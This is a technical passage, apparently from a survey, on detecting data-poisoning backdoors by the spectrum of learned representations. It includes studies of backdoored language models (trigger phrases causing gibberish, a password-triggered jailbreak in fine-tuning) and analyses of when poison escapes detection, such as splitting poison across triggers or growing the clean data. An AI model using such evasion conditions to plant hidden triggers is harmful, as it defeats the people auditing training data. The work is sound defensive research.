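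The lemma also concerns the population covariance, which a small sample may estimate badly. Its requirement on ‖Δ‖² is 6(1 − ε)/√γ times the threshold. This factor is about 50 in the first row of the table, but below 1 for a class of 100 examples with 4,096 dimensions and 5% poisoned. In that class, the population covariance could meet the lemma's requirement while the poison remained undetectable from the sample's top eigenvalue.

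The example with 4,096 dimensions and 1% poisoned has the opposite problem to the 1.5σ case. If the means are 9σ apart, the groups are almost perfectly separable, and a cut halfway between the means would misplace only about three Gaussian examples in a million. But a defender who doesn't already know the right direction can't find it from the top eigenvalue, because 50 poisoned images are too few to make it stand out from the noise in 4,096 dimensions.

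This suggests a rough rule for when the threshold matters. Write k = εn for the number of poisoned examples. When ε is small, the condition becomes

‖Δ‖²/σ² > √(pn)/k.

Suppose the two means must be about 6σ apart to sort the examples well, so that a cut halfway between them is 3σ from each. The required distance may be larger, since the top eigenvector is inaccurate near the threshold. The BBP threshold exceeds 6σ only if k is below √(pn)/36. In a class of 5,000, that is about 16 images when p = 64 and about 126 when p = 4,096.

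The CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier planted between 125 and 500 images. The threshold hardly matters for the averaged representation, because an attack large enough to work, with poisoned images separated enough from clean ones to sort, would clear it easily. The threshold can limit detection for the full representation, and the 125-image attack is almost exactly at the size where it starts to do so.

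### A fixed number of poisoned examples

If k stays fixed while the class grows, the poisoned direction becomes harder to see. Adding clean examples lowers the threshold, √γ = √(p/n), as n^(−1/2), but it lowers ℓ, which is roughly k‖Δ‖²/(nσ²), faster, as 1/n. The distance ‖Δ‖ needed for visibility therefore grows as n^(1/4).

With 250 poisoned examples in 4,096 dimensions, that distance is 4.4σ for a class of 5,000, 9.0σ for 100,000 and 28σ for 10 million. If the distance is fixed at 10σ, the group drops below the threshold once the class has more than about 150,000 examples. With 64 dimensions, the group would remain visible until the class had almost 10 million.

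If attackers had to poison a constant share of the data, larger datasets would favour the defender, because with ε fixed the required distance falls as n^(−1/4). Research on poisoning language models long assumed a constant share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this assumption wrong for the attacks they tried.

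The experiment used 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text at each size was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

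Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

This is the unfavourable case for a spectral detector. Multiplying the clean data by 20, roughly the range covered by the models trained from scratch, multiplies the required distance by 20^(1/4), or about 2.1. A hundredfold increase, as in the fine-tuning experiments, multiplies it by about 3.2. The poison therefore becomes harder to detect even if the attacker plants no more documents. But the required distance grows only as the fourth root of the amount of clean data, so a moderately wider separation would offset the increase.

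It is not known whether the separation widens. A model that learns the trigger equally well from a much smaller share of its data may well also separate the poisoned documents more widely, but Souly and colleagues didn't measure representations or run a spectral detector. The formula is also harder to apply to text collected for training from scratch, which has no class labels. A detector would have to treat the whole collection as one class or find another way to divide it, and the assumption of equal variance in every direction would fit such varied text very poorly. The fine-tuning result matches the formula's setting more closely, because a defender could, for instance, examine only the examples in which the assistant complies with a request.

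Narrowing the search like this helps because it removes clean examples and keeps the poison. Discarding 99% of the clean data without losing any poisoned examples reduces the required distance by a factor of about 3.2, as long as the poison remains a small share of what is left. Halving the data at random raises the required distance by 19%, because it also halves k.

### Several triggers in one class

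An attacker could also divide the poison among several triggers. Suppose that m triggers have equal shares of the poisoned examples, and that they shift their groups by the same distance ‖Δ‖ in mutually orthogonal directions. The mixture calculation then gives m spikes instead of one. If ℓ is the spike strength for a single group with all the poison, one of the m spikes has strength ℓ/m and the other m − 1 have strength ℓ/(m(1 − ε)), which is close to ℓ/m when ε is small.

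By Baik and Silverstein's theorem, each spike crosses the threshold independently of the others. Splitting a fixed number of poisoned images among m triggers therefore increases the required distance by a factor of roughly √m. For a class of 5,000 images in 4,096 dimensions, 250 images with one trigger become visible at 4.4σ, but five triggers with 50 images each become visible only at about 9.5σ. If these spikes cross the threshold, the defender should see several outlying eigenvalues close together, and removing examples along the top eigenvector alone would miss part of the poison.

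An attacker who divides the poison among m triggers still needs enough examples to install a backdoor for each one. If each backdoor takes k examples, the attacker needs mk in total, and each group is about as visible as it would have been by itself. The triggers' directions may also not be perpendicular, especially if all the triggers lead to the same label. If every pair of directions has a cosine of ρ, the strongest spike has strength (1 + (m − 1)ρ)ℓ/m. With five triggers and a cosine of 0.25, that is twice ℓ/m.

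These results assume that m stays fixed as p grows. Forner and colleagues studied what happens when the number of equal spikes is instead a fixed fraction of the dimension. Noise then spreads the spikes into a continuous band, and the question becomes whether the whole band separates from the bulk. In the notation used here, for p ≤ n and a small ratio m/p, they find that this requires each spike to have a strength of about

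√γ [1 + 1.5(1 + √γ)^(2/3)(m/p)^(1/3)].

Because of the cube root, even a small fraction matters. With p = 4,096 and n = 5,000, 41 triggers make up 1% of the dimension and raise the required strength per trigger by about 50%, or the required distance by about 22%. Ten triggers would raise the strength by about 31%, though the formula is only approximate for so few. Finotello and colleagues also note that signals with as few as ten directions, in matrices of size about 1,000, deviate significantly from the predictions for a fixed number of spikes. Forner and colleagues derived their result with the replica method, a statistical physics technique with some unproven steps, but their simulations closely match the result.

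A defender does not need a separate band to raise an alarm. When the number of spikes is a fixed fraction of the dimension, the spikes push up the edge of the merged bulk, so the top eigenvalue can exceed the pure-noise edge before any band splits off.

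## How well the top eigenvector sorts poisoned from clean examples

An eigenvalue above the edge suggests that a class contains a second group, but a defender needs the eigenvector to remove that group. Random matrix theory also gives the eigenvector's accuracy, which determines how many poisoned examples a detector can catch.

### Two overlaps

Divided by σ√n, the centred data matrix of a poisoned class is N + θuvᵀ, where v points along Δ and u records which examples are poisoned. Call its top singular vectors û and v̂. The vector v̂ has p entries, is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance, and estimates v. The vector û has n entries, one for each example, and estimates u. The overlap of an estimate is its squared inner product with the true vector, so it is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. If ℓ > √γ, the two overlaps approach

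⟨v̂, v⟩² = (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ(ℓ + γ)) for the direction, and

⟨û, u⟩² = (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)) for the examples,

as n and p grow. If ℓ is below √γ, both approach zero.

Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, proved the first formula for Gaussian data with fewer dimensions than examples. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, gave a simpler derivation that covers any γ. In his model, each example is a random coefficient times a fixed vector, plus Gaussian noise. The coefficient only has to have mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. It can therefore take one value for clean examples and another for poisoned ones, so the theorem applies directly to a poisoned class. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived both overlaps from the same equations that give the threshold. Wang and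 Fan (2017), in *Asymptotics of empirical eigenstructure for high dimensional spiked covariance*, extended Paul's results to spikes that grow with the size of the data.

The two formulas differ only in whether γ or 1 appears in the denominator. v̂ is the better estimate when there are fewer dimensions than examples, and û is better when there are more.

### From overlap to separation

The second overlap determines how well filtering works. An example's projection onto v̂ is its entry in û times the top singular value, and its outlier score is the square of that projection. Because the singular value is the same for every example, ranking examples by outlier score is the same as ranking them by their squared entries in û.

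The entries of the true vector u take only two values. Since u has length 1 and its entries sum to zero, the entry is (1 − ε)/√(nε(1 − ε)) for a poisoned example and −ε/√(nε(1 − ε)) for a clean one. These values differ by 1/√(nε(1 − ε)).

If a² is the second overlap, the estimate û is a times u plus a remainder of length √(1 − a²) at right angles to u. If the noise is Gaussian, the remainder is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to u. For large n, its entries look like independent Gaussian noise with variance (1 − a²)/n. *Estimation of Low-Rank Matrices via Approximate Message Passing* (Montanari and Venkataramanan, 2017) describes the outlying eigenvectors of symmetric matrices in the same way, as a scaled copy of the signal plus Gaussian noise, and treats rectangular matrices analogously.

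Let d be the distance between the two groups' average entries in û, measured in standard deviations of this noise. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives

d² = a²/((1 − a²)ε(1 − ε)) = (ℓ² − γ)/((ℓ + γ)ε(1 − ε)).

As γ goes to 0, this tends to ℓ/(ε(1 − ε)), which is ‖Δ‖²/σ². With unlimited data, the defender therefore sees the groups at their true distance. For any γ, substituting the definition of ℓ gives

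d² = (‖Δ‖²/σ²)⟨v̂, v⟩²,

so the separation is the true distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between v̂ and Δ.

An inaccurate eigenvector can therefore sort well if the groups are far enough apart. In the class of 5,000 images with 4,096 dimensions and 1% poisoned, with the group means 12σ apart, the direction overlap is only 0.38, which means v̂ points 52° away from Δ. But d is still 7.4, and the groups hardly overlap. The proof by Tran and colleagues similarly needs a wide enough gap along the top eigenvector, but not an accurate eigenvector.

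*Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings* (Lee, Zou and Wright, 2010) provides a way to split the loss of accuracy into two parts. The squared correlation between an example's projection on v̂ and its projection on the true direction v tends to 1 − γ/ℓ². Even the projection on v reveals an example's group only imperfectly, because a share ℓ/(1 + ℓ) of its variance comes from the gap and the rest is noise. Multiplying the two quantities gives the second overlap. The first factor reflects error in estimating the direction, which shrinks with more data. The second reflects noise along the true direction, which would remain even if the defender knew Δ.

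Lee and colleagues also studied applying v̂ to new examples, as a defender might do to screen later uploads. The new projections are ℓ/(ℓ + γ) times as large as those of the original sample, because the noise in each original example pulled v̂ slightly towards that example. In a simulation with 100 samples and 5,000 variables, they estimated this factor at 0.465 for the top eigenvector. The gap and the noise shrink equally, so d is the same for new and original examples, but a cut-off chosen on the original scores would be too high for new ones. With 4,096 dimensions, 5,000 examples, 5% poisoned and means 6σ apart, the factor is 0.68, so squared scores shrink by more than half.

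### A visible group that cannot be picked out

Suppose that a class has 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, that the averaged representation has 64 dimensions, and that the group means are 2σ apart. Then γ = 0.0128 and ℓ = 0.0475 × 4 = 0.19, well above the threshold of 0.113. The top eigenvalue settles at 1.270σ², above the edge of 1.239σ². The difference is nearly four times the size of the fluctuations at the edge, so a defender who trusted the noise model could reasonably conclude that the class contains a second group.

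The eigenvector is also fairly accurate, with a direction overlap of 0.60. But the overlap for the examples is only 0.10, and

d² = (0.0361 − 0.0128)/(0.2028 × 0.0475) ≈ 2.42,

which gives d ≈ 1.56. In units of the noise, the clean projections centre on −εd = −0.08 and the poisoned ones on (1 − ε)d = 1.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. Deleting the 7.5% of examples with the highest squared scores removes everything more than 1.88 from zero. That catches 34% of the poisoned examples. On average, the defender deletes 375 images, of which 86 are poisoned and 289 clean, and leaves 164 poisoned images in the class.

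Random deletion would have caught about 19 poisoned examples, so the scores do help find them. The eigenvector's inaccuracy contributes to the difficulty, but most of it comes from the heavy overlap between groups 2σ apart. Even with the exact direction of Δ, the same procedure would have caught only 121.

The next table repeats the calculation for other distances and for the full representation, again with 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. The last column assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the top 7.5% of examples are deleted.

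| Dimension p | Distance between means | Direction overlap | Example overlap | d | Share of poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2σ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.56 | 34% |
| 64 | 3σ | 0.90 | 0.28 | 2.85 | 74% |
| 64 | 4σ | 0.96 | 0.42 | 3.92 | 93% |
| 4,096 | 4.5σ | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.12 | 22% |
| 4,096 | 5σ | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.49 | 64% |
| 4,096 | 6σ | 0.49 | 0.45 | 4.19 | 96% |

In 64 dimensions, the poisoned group becomes visible at a distance of about 1.5σ, but the detector doesn't catch nine tenths of it until nearly 4σ. In 4,096 dimensions, the group becomes visible at about 4.4σ, and the detector catches almost all of it by 6σ. Detecting that a class is poisoned without being able to pick out the poisoned examples is therefore mainly a problem in low-dimensional representations, where the eigenvalue responds to groups that are still thoroughly mixed with the clean examples. In high dimensions,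 a group distant enough to be visible is usually almost distant enough to sort.

When the poisoned group is very small and the dimension is high, the top eigenvector can sort out much of the poison before the top eigenvalue clearly reveals it. With 4,096 dimensions, 50 poisoned examples in 5,000 and a spike 10% above the threshold, the top eigenvalue exceeds the edge by only about one typical fluctuation. But the means are about 10σ apart, and the formula gives d ≈ 3.1. Deleting the 75 examples with the highest scores would remove about two thirds of the poison, while a test based on the eigenvalue could easily miss the poisoning.

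That prediction is fragile because it relies on limits for infinitely large matrices. Nadler showed that in a finite sample, the largest eigenvalue produced by noise can overtake the one produced by the signal. The top eigenvector then suddenly loses its relation to the true direction and points in a random one, which he calls a "loss of tracking". Near the threshold, the ranking might therefore be usable in one sample and worthless in another of the same size. When the ranking fails, the poisoned direction may survive in the second or third eigenvector, where a detector that uses only the first would miss it.

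### What squaring the score costs

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, since −v̂ is an eigenvector whenever v̂ is. Squaring the projections removes this ambiguity, but it also treats both ends of the axis alike when the poison lies at only one of them. In the example with 64 dimensions and means 2σ apart, about 170 of the 375 deleted images come from the end opposite the poison. If the defender ranked by signed projection and deleted only from the poisoned end, deleting 375 images would remove about 120 poisoned ones instead of 86.

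When only a small minority of examples are poisoned, the skewness of the projections can show which end contains them, because they stretch the tail on their side. In this example, the skewness is about 0.14, roughly four times its standard error of 0.035. This method assumes that the clean projections are symmetric, which may not be true of real activations.

When both groups have the same Gaussian noise, the best possible ranking orders the examples by their signed position along the true Δ, and with 375 deletions it catches about 156 of the 250 poisoned examples. Some of the difference between the eigenvector's 120 and this 156 may be recoverable. Montanari and Venkataramanan show that an algorithm that starts from the top eigenvector and repeatedly refines it, using the known distribution of the signal's entries, can do much better than the eigenvector alone. The vector u suits this approach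 because its entries take just two values, though the defender would need at least an estimate of ε.

Squared scores separate poisoned from clean examples less well as the poisoned share ε rises toward 1/2. If the outlier scores are rescaled to average 1 over the class, they are n times the squared entries of u. Without noise, the clean scores then centre on ε/(1 − ε) and the poisoned scores on (1 − ε)/ε. These values are 0.1 and 10 at ε = 1/11, 0.43 and 2.33 at ε = 0.3, and both 1 at ε = 1/2. Noise multiplies each value by a² and adds 1 − a², which brings the two closer together but doesn't change their order.

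If half the class is poisoned and the noise is symmetric, squared scores rank the examples no better than chance, however far apart the groups are. The spike is also strongest in this case, because ε(1 − ε) is largest at ε = 1/2, so the top eigenvalue is easiest to detect when the scores are least useful.

Squared scores deteriorate well before half of the class is poisoned. They rank examples by distance from the class mean, which is εd for the clean centre and (1 − ε)d for the poisoned one. These distances differ by (1 − 2ε)d, while the centres' signed projections differ by d. With 40% of the class poisoned and d = 6, a cut on the signed projections halfway between the centres would misplace only about one example in 700. But the centres are 2.4 and 3.6 from the mean, and a randomly chosen poisoned example has a higher squared score than a randomly chosen clean one only about 80% of the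 time.

When more than half the examples are poisoned, the clean ones look like the outliers. Suppose that 3,000 of 5,000 examples are poisoned and the two groups are very far apart. A defender who knows the poisoned share ε and applies Tran and colleagues' quota of 1.5εn deletes 4,500 examples. This removes all 2,000 clean examples first, then 2,500 poisoned ones, leaving only 500 poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues' definition of spectral separability excludes this case by requiring ε < 1/2.

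Poison can't reach such shares when an attacker supplies a few hundred images to a class of 5,000, but it might in a small class or one collected mostly from a single untrusted source. A defender could also cause this by accident, because discarding clean examples to expose the poison raises ε and could leave the poison in the majority.

### Clustering along the axis

A defender can avoid these problems by looking for two groups among the signed projections instead of deleting the most extreme examples. In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the examples' projections on the top eigenvector. They use the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input image rather than the representation, but the one-dimensional problem is the same. The fit determines the cut-off, so the defender doesn't need to know the poisoned share. When 40% of the class is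 poisoned and d = 6, a cut between the fitted groups would separate poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly.

The same fit can help find the poisoned class. Chan and Ong reasoned that two groups fitted to a clean class should nearly coincide, while those fitted to a poisoned class should lie apart. In all 18 of their CIFAR-10 experiments (nine pairs of classes, each with a small and a large trigger), the poisoned class had the groups that differed most. They also prove a bound on the number of misclassified examples that improves as the poison signal strengthens. The bound's constants are unspecified, so a defender can't use it to calculate the separation needed in practice.

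Clustering separates heavily overlapping groups poorly. Two equally large Gaussian groups with the same spread produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and a 5% minority needs a wider gap. At d = 1.56, the poison appears only as a slight thickening of one tail, and k-means would probably split the clean group through the middle.

Clustering also doesn't tell the defender which group is poisoned. Chan and Ong subtract the class average and take the group centred near zero to be the clean one. This works only when most of the class is clean, because only then is the average near the clean mean. At ε = 1/2, the two groups are equally far from zero, and above that the rule picks the wrong one. Chen and colleagues' retraining test might not identify the poisoned group either, because a network retrained without the real birds could well assign them to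 some other class, just as one retrained without the marked planes would do with those. When the groups are well separated, a few examples that the defender has verified as clean would be enough to identify the clean group, because nearly all of them would fall in it.

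## How training creates the separation that detectors rely on

The results so far take the gap Δ between poisoned and clean examples as given. In practice, an attacker chooses a trigger, a false label and the number of poisoned examples, and training on these examples produces Δ. Several theories of simplified models now give a more precise account of the idea that training amplifies a trigger because it predicts the label.

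### Amplification has to come from training

*Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) follows a few spikes in the input data through the layers of a network with random, untrained weights. Each layer has its own version of the BBP threshold, and a spike that fails to cross it disappears into the bulk. The number of spikes never increases with depth, and neither does the alignment of their eigenvectors with the original signal. The paper proves this for wide, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. The result suggests that an untrained network would make a poisoned group harder to find than it was in the pixels.

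Training changes this from the first step. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a two-layer network and took one step of gradient descent on its first-layer weights W, with the second-layer weights a held fixed. The update is nearly a matrix of rank one:

W₁ ≈ W₀ + κgaᵀ, with g = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Here W₀ holds the random starting weights, xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and labels, and κ combines the step size with a constant that depends on the activation function. The vector g is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, so it points towards what distinguishes inputs with high labels from those with low ones. If the step is large enough to cross another BBP threshold, the weights acquire an outlying singular value. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) finds the same label-weighted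 average in the spike after a much larger step. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) shows that, with enough examples, the analysis can replace this average with the direction the network is supposed to learn.

Ba and colleagues' model contains no poisoned examples, but their formula can be used to estimate the effect of a trigger. Suppose that a share φ of the training set carries a trigger αt and is labeled +1, where t is a vector of length 1 and α is the trigger's strength. If t is otherwise unrelated to the labels, g has a component of about φα along t. Adding the trigger to a new input then shifts the signals entering the hidden units by an extra κφα²a. Doubling the share of poisoned examples doubles this learned shift, and doubling the trigger's strength quadruples it. This estimate applies a theorem about clean Gaussian data to a case it wasn't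 proved for, and it covers only one training step. For linear regression, the complete calculation can be done with poison included.

### Ridge regression with a poisoned class

*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) starts with n inputs of Gaussian noise in p dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. A random half of the inputs have the label +1 and the rest have −1. The attacker takes φn inputs from the −1 half, adds αt to each and changes their labels to +1. The defender fits a ridge regression, which chooses weights β to minimise the squared error plus a penalty λ‖β‖². The model classifies an input x by the sign of its score βᵀx.

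As n and p grow with p/n fixed at c, the score of a new input with the trigger approaches a Gaussian distribution whose mean is

s/(1 + s), with s = qφα².

The factor q is the average of x/(x + λ) over the eigenvalues x of the clean sample covariance. It equals 1 when there is no penalty and p < n, and it falls as λ rises. Granziol and Flynn give the mean as 2s/(1 + s), but the 2 seems to be an error. With it, inputs with a very strong trigger would score near 2, although every label is 1 or −1, and the component of β along t would be longer than β itself when c is small.

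The score's standard deviation is the length of β. Without a penalty and with little poison, it is close to √(c/(1 − c)), so the dimension ratio affects the attack through noise, not the mean. With α = 5 and c = 0.013, the ratio for the MNIST digits, the attack succeeds on 58% of marked inputs if 0.1% of the data is poisoned, 95% if 1% is, and 99% if 2% is, where chance is 50%. Raising c to 0.5 lowers the success rate at 1% poisoning to 58%. Granziol and Flynn saw the same sharp rise and plateau in experiments on MNIST and ImageNet as the poisoned share grew.

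Regularisation has a less obvious effect. A larger penalty shrinks the score that the trigger adds, but it also shrinks the noise. In the example with 1% poisoned, the noise shrinks more, and success rises from 95% towards 98% as λ grows. Granziol and Flynn report that the effect isn't always in one direction, but that stronger regularisation tends to help the attacker at realistic settings. (With a very large penalty, β becomes proportional to g, the direction of the first gradient step.)

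The product φα² also determines how visible the poison is in the raw data. The +1 class contains about n/2 clean examples, so the poisoned share of that class is ε ≈ 2φ and the spike strength is ℓ ≈ 2φα². If the noise is equal in every direction, the poison is visible before any training when ℓ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.16 in the example. Poisoning 1% of the data gives ℓ = 0.48, so the attack that works 95% of the time is visible. At 0.1% poison, the attack barely works and ℓ is 0.05, below the threshold.

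An attacker can use fewer poisoned examples by making each one stronger, because φ and α affect s only through the product φα². *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. For a linear classifier, the guarantee requires an example whose norm is more than nτR, where R bounds the norms of the clean examples and τ bounds the cosines of their angles with the poisoned one. With 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, τ is about 0.17, so the norm would have to be roughly 10,000R. One such example would add over a thousand times as much variance as all the clean data contributes across all directions combined. Much smaller norms worked in the paper's experiments, and the paper explicitly does not address detectability.

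### The trigger in the input Hessian

Granziol and Flynn look for the backdoor in the trained model instead of the covariance of its representations. They use the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over examples. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the input changes in each direction. For their regression it equals ββᵀ, so its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along β, which is partly aligned with the trigger.

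The model's weight vector β may overlap only slightly with the trigger direction t. Dividing the mean score by its standard deviation shows that the attack succeeds with probability Φ(α√overlap), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With α = 5, c = 0.013 and 1% of the data poisoned, the attack works 95% of the time with an overlap of only 0.11. Raising the poisoned share to 10% raises the overlap to 0.63. A strong trigger needs only a small part of the model's weight, so a backdoor can work even when the top eigenvector doesn't yet show it clearly.

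Granziol and Flynn's experiments fit this. On MNIST, they put a 2 × 2 cross on 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and relabelled them 0. The attack then succeeded 79.8% of the time against a softmax regression, and the cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. The second eigenvector looked like the first eigenvector of a clean model, much as the poison in Tran and colleagues' data moved the clean singular values down one place. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the spectral gap disappeared at poisoning rates where the attack still worked. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the image of the trigger was blurrier.

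They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to comply with harmful requests that contained a password. The pieces of the password rose from below 30,000th place to between 57th and 97th when ranked by the size of their entries in the top eigenvector. But those entries were still at most a fortieth as large as the largest one, so a defender who didn't know the password would have had many other candidates to examine.

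Training settings matter as much as the poison. With 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 2.4% of the time at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77.2% at 0.03. The network trained at the lower rate was also about four points less accurate on clean images, so it may have learned less of everything. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, trained networks with a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the input. At the strongest penalty in one comparison, with 2% poisoned, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time after 90 passes through the data and 70.7% after 450. Therefore, neither the trigger nor the number of poisoned examples alone can predict Δ.

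### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

In Granziol and Flynn's calculation, the attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards. In practice, a sticker on a real stop sign may have to be small, but the attacker can make the mark on the training images as strong as they like. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the trigger's strength at test time and varies only the training strength α. Its data are also more realistic, with two Gaussian classes centred on μ and −μ that share a covariance C, which can be larger in some directions than in others. As before, a fraction φ of the training set consists of examples from the −1 class with αt added and their labels flipped.

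For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, the weight that the model puts on the trigger approaches

h(α) = Aα/(B + Dα²),

where A, B and D are positive and don't depend on α. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/D), and then falls towards zero. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough, and that small weight does little for the weaker trigger used at test time. Flynn and colleagues prove that a finite peak also exists for other convex losses, including the logistic loss. Meanwhile, accuracy on clean data rises with α, because the model has to compromise less to fit the poison. They saw both effects in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned and results averaged over 25 runs.

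The peak weight is also largest when the trigger lies in the direction where clean data vary least, because least squares gives more weight to a direction that has the same association with the label but less noise. Training amplifies the trigger in this way because the learned weight depends on the trigger's size relative to the variance along its own direction, whereas PCA on raw data ranks directions by their total variance.

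We can use the formula to see how visible the best attack is. If the clean variance along t is σₜ², the weight peaks at a training strength of at least σₜ/√φ. When φ is small, ε ≈ 2φ, so the gap adds at least about 2σₜ² to the variance of the +1 class along t. If the clean data has equal variance in every direction, this is a spike of strength about 2, which is above the BBP threshold whenever there are fewer dimensions than training examples. But if the trigger lies along a direction in which photographs hardly vary, 2σₜ² may be tiny compared with the variance from lighting and background. That would explain how a strong attack can leave no sign in the top eigenvector of the pixel covariance.

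(Attack success can peak at a somewhat lower α than the trigger's weight does, because the weight on the genuine class difference keeps growing and works against the attacker.)

Past the peak, a stronger training trigger makes the poisoned inputs more visible by pushing them further from the clean ones, but it also makes the backdoor less successful. A highly visible group is therefore not proof of a dangerous backdoor, and an attacker who knows the theory has no reason to use such a strong trigger. Flynn and colleagues don't study detectors, so these points about visibility are inferences from their model.

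### Why the separation may shrink again near the output

The squared-loss model also shows a limit to amplification. As α grows, the average score of the poisoned training examples approaches 1, their label. The clean examples of the same class have an average score slightly below 1, which gets closer to 1 as the two classes move further apart. The poisoned examples get their score from the trigger, and the clean ones get theirs from the class difference. A hidden layer can keep these two signals in separate directions, but the output adds them together. Training therefore makes the network register the trigger, but also rewards it for treating all examples with the same label alike.

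Granziol measured the result just before the final layer of CIFAR-10 networks with 1% poison. The clean means of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's clean mean. Adding the trigger moved their images to 1.1 to 1.8 units from that mean, which is less than the target class's own spread of 2.2, combined over all coordinates. He describes the images with the trigger as near-clones of clean target images.

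A spectral detector might still catch them, because the gap lies along one direction while the spread of 2.2 covers many. If the representation had 64 coordinates with equal variance, the standard deviation σ along each would be about 0.28 and the gap would be 4σ to 6.5σ, easily enough to detect and mostly enough to sort poisoned examples from clean ones. If most of the spread lay along a few directions, as is common near the output of a trained network, the gap could be much harder to find. An earlier layer may work better, and Tran and colleagues got their best average results from the second-to-last residual unit.

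Granziol proves that some effective backdoors are undetectable in the spectrum of the input Hessian. In his model, a kernel regression, the trigger changes the score at a marked input by an amount F, and the resulting eigenvalue is RF². For a Gaussian kernel of width L, R = r²/L⁴, where r is the distance from the marked input to a tight cluster of poisoned training examples. When r is close to zero, F remains large but the eigenvalue approaches zero, because the marked input is near a peak of the score, where the score is almost flat. The covariance of the representations depends on the distance between the poisoned cluster and the clean examples, which isn't in this formula, so the abstract's phrase "provably spectrally undetectable" is too broad.

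### Testing data with features learned from the same data

The theorems behind the BBP threshold and the overlaps assume that the noise in the examples is independent of any choice the defender makes. But in spectral detection, the network that computes the representations has been trained on the same examples being tested. The mixture identity still holds because it is plain algebra, but the position of the edge and the formulas for the eigenvector's accuracy might not.

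Most of the theory of learned features avoids the problem by studying the features on data that wasn't used for training. Ba and colleagues note that reusing the training data "significantly complicates the analysis" and compute their features on a fresh sample. Wang and colleagues describe the spikes of a trained network's representation on independent test data. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026), however, includes a theorem for a second gradient step that reuses the data of the first. In its calculation, each example's own contribution to the earlier gradient adds a term of ‖xᵢ‖²yᵢ/n. For inputs with variance 1 in each of p dimensions, this term is about p/n times the example's label, so it doesn't vanish when p and n grow in proportion.

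Linear regression gives the size of the effect exactly. By a standard identity for least squares without a penalty, the score of a training example in a large sample is

(1 − c) × (the score it would have had if left out of training) + c × (its label),

with c = p/n < 1. All examples in the class under test have the same label, so the second term moves them all by the same amount. The first term shrinks the gap between poisoned and clean scores and the noise around them by the same factor. The ranking of the examples therefore survives, and so does the separation measured in standard deviations.

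The variance of the scores does change, by a factor of (1 − c)². At c = 0.013 it is 97% of its value on fresh data, but at c = 0.5 it is only 25%. A defender who set an alarm threshold using clean data the network had never seen could then greatly overestimate the variance expected in the training data and miss a real spike. This suggests that dependence does more harm when deciding whether a class is poisoned than when ranking the examples within it.

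A deep network may behave worse than this. It can have many more parameters than examples and fit almost every training label, and its training gives more weight to examples it still misclassifies. An unusual clean image could then move differently from a typical one with the same label, which would also disrupt the ranking. The regression result and the theorems on one or two gradient steps don't give the size of this error after full training.

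A defender could restore independence by training the network on half of the data and testing the other half, then swapping the two. Halving the class raises the distance needed for visibility by about 19%. It also halves the poison that each network learns from, which may reduce the actual distance Δ. In the attack with 500 marked planes, each network would train on about 250, which did not meet Tran and colleagues' standard for a backdoor.

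## Unequal clean variance and whitening

The formulas for the threshold and the overlaps assume that clean representations vary equally in every direction, but real ones do not. In the bird class that Tran and colleagues poisoned, the clean images had a variance of about 285 along their own top eigenvector. Along the line between the clean and poisoned means, the variance within the groups was at most about 90. Their detector worked because the 500 marked plane images added about 384 to the variance along that line, making it the direction of greatest variance.

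At the same distance, 125 marked planes would have added only about 110, bringing the total along the line to at most 200, and the top eigenvector would have pointed to some harmless difference between photographs of birds. By the same arithmetic, the top eigenvector points to the poison once there are somewhere between 230 and 350 marked planes. This fits the results: the detector left 57 marked planes in the class when there were 250 and only 7 when there were 500. It may also explain why Hayase and colleagues found that the same detector removed none of 125 marked trucks.

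### Eigenvalues that separate without reaching the top

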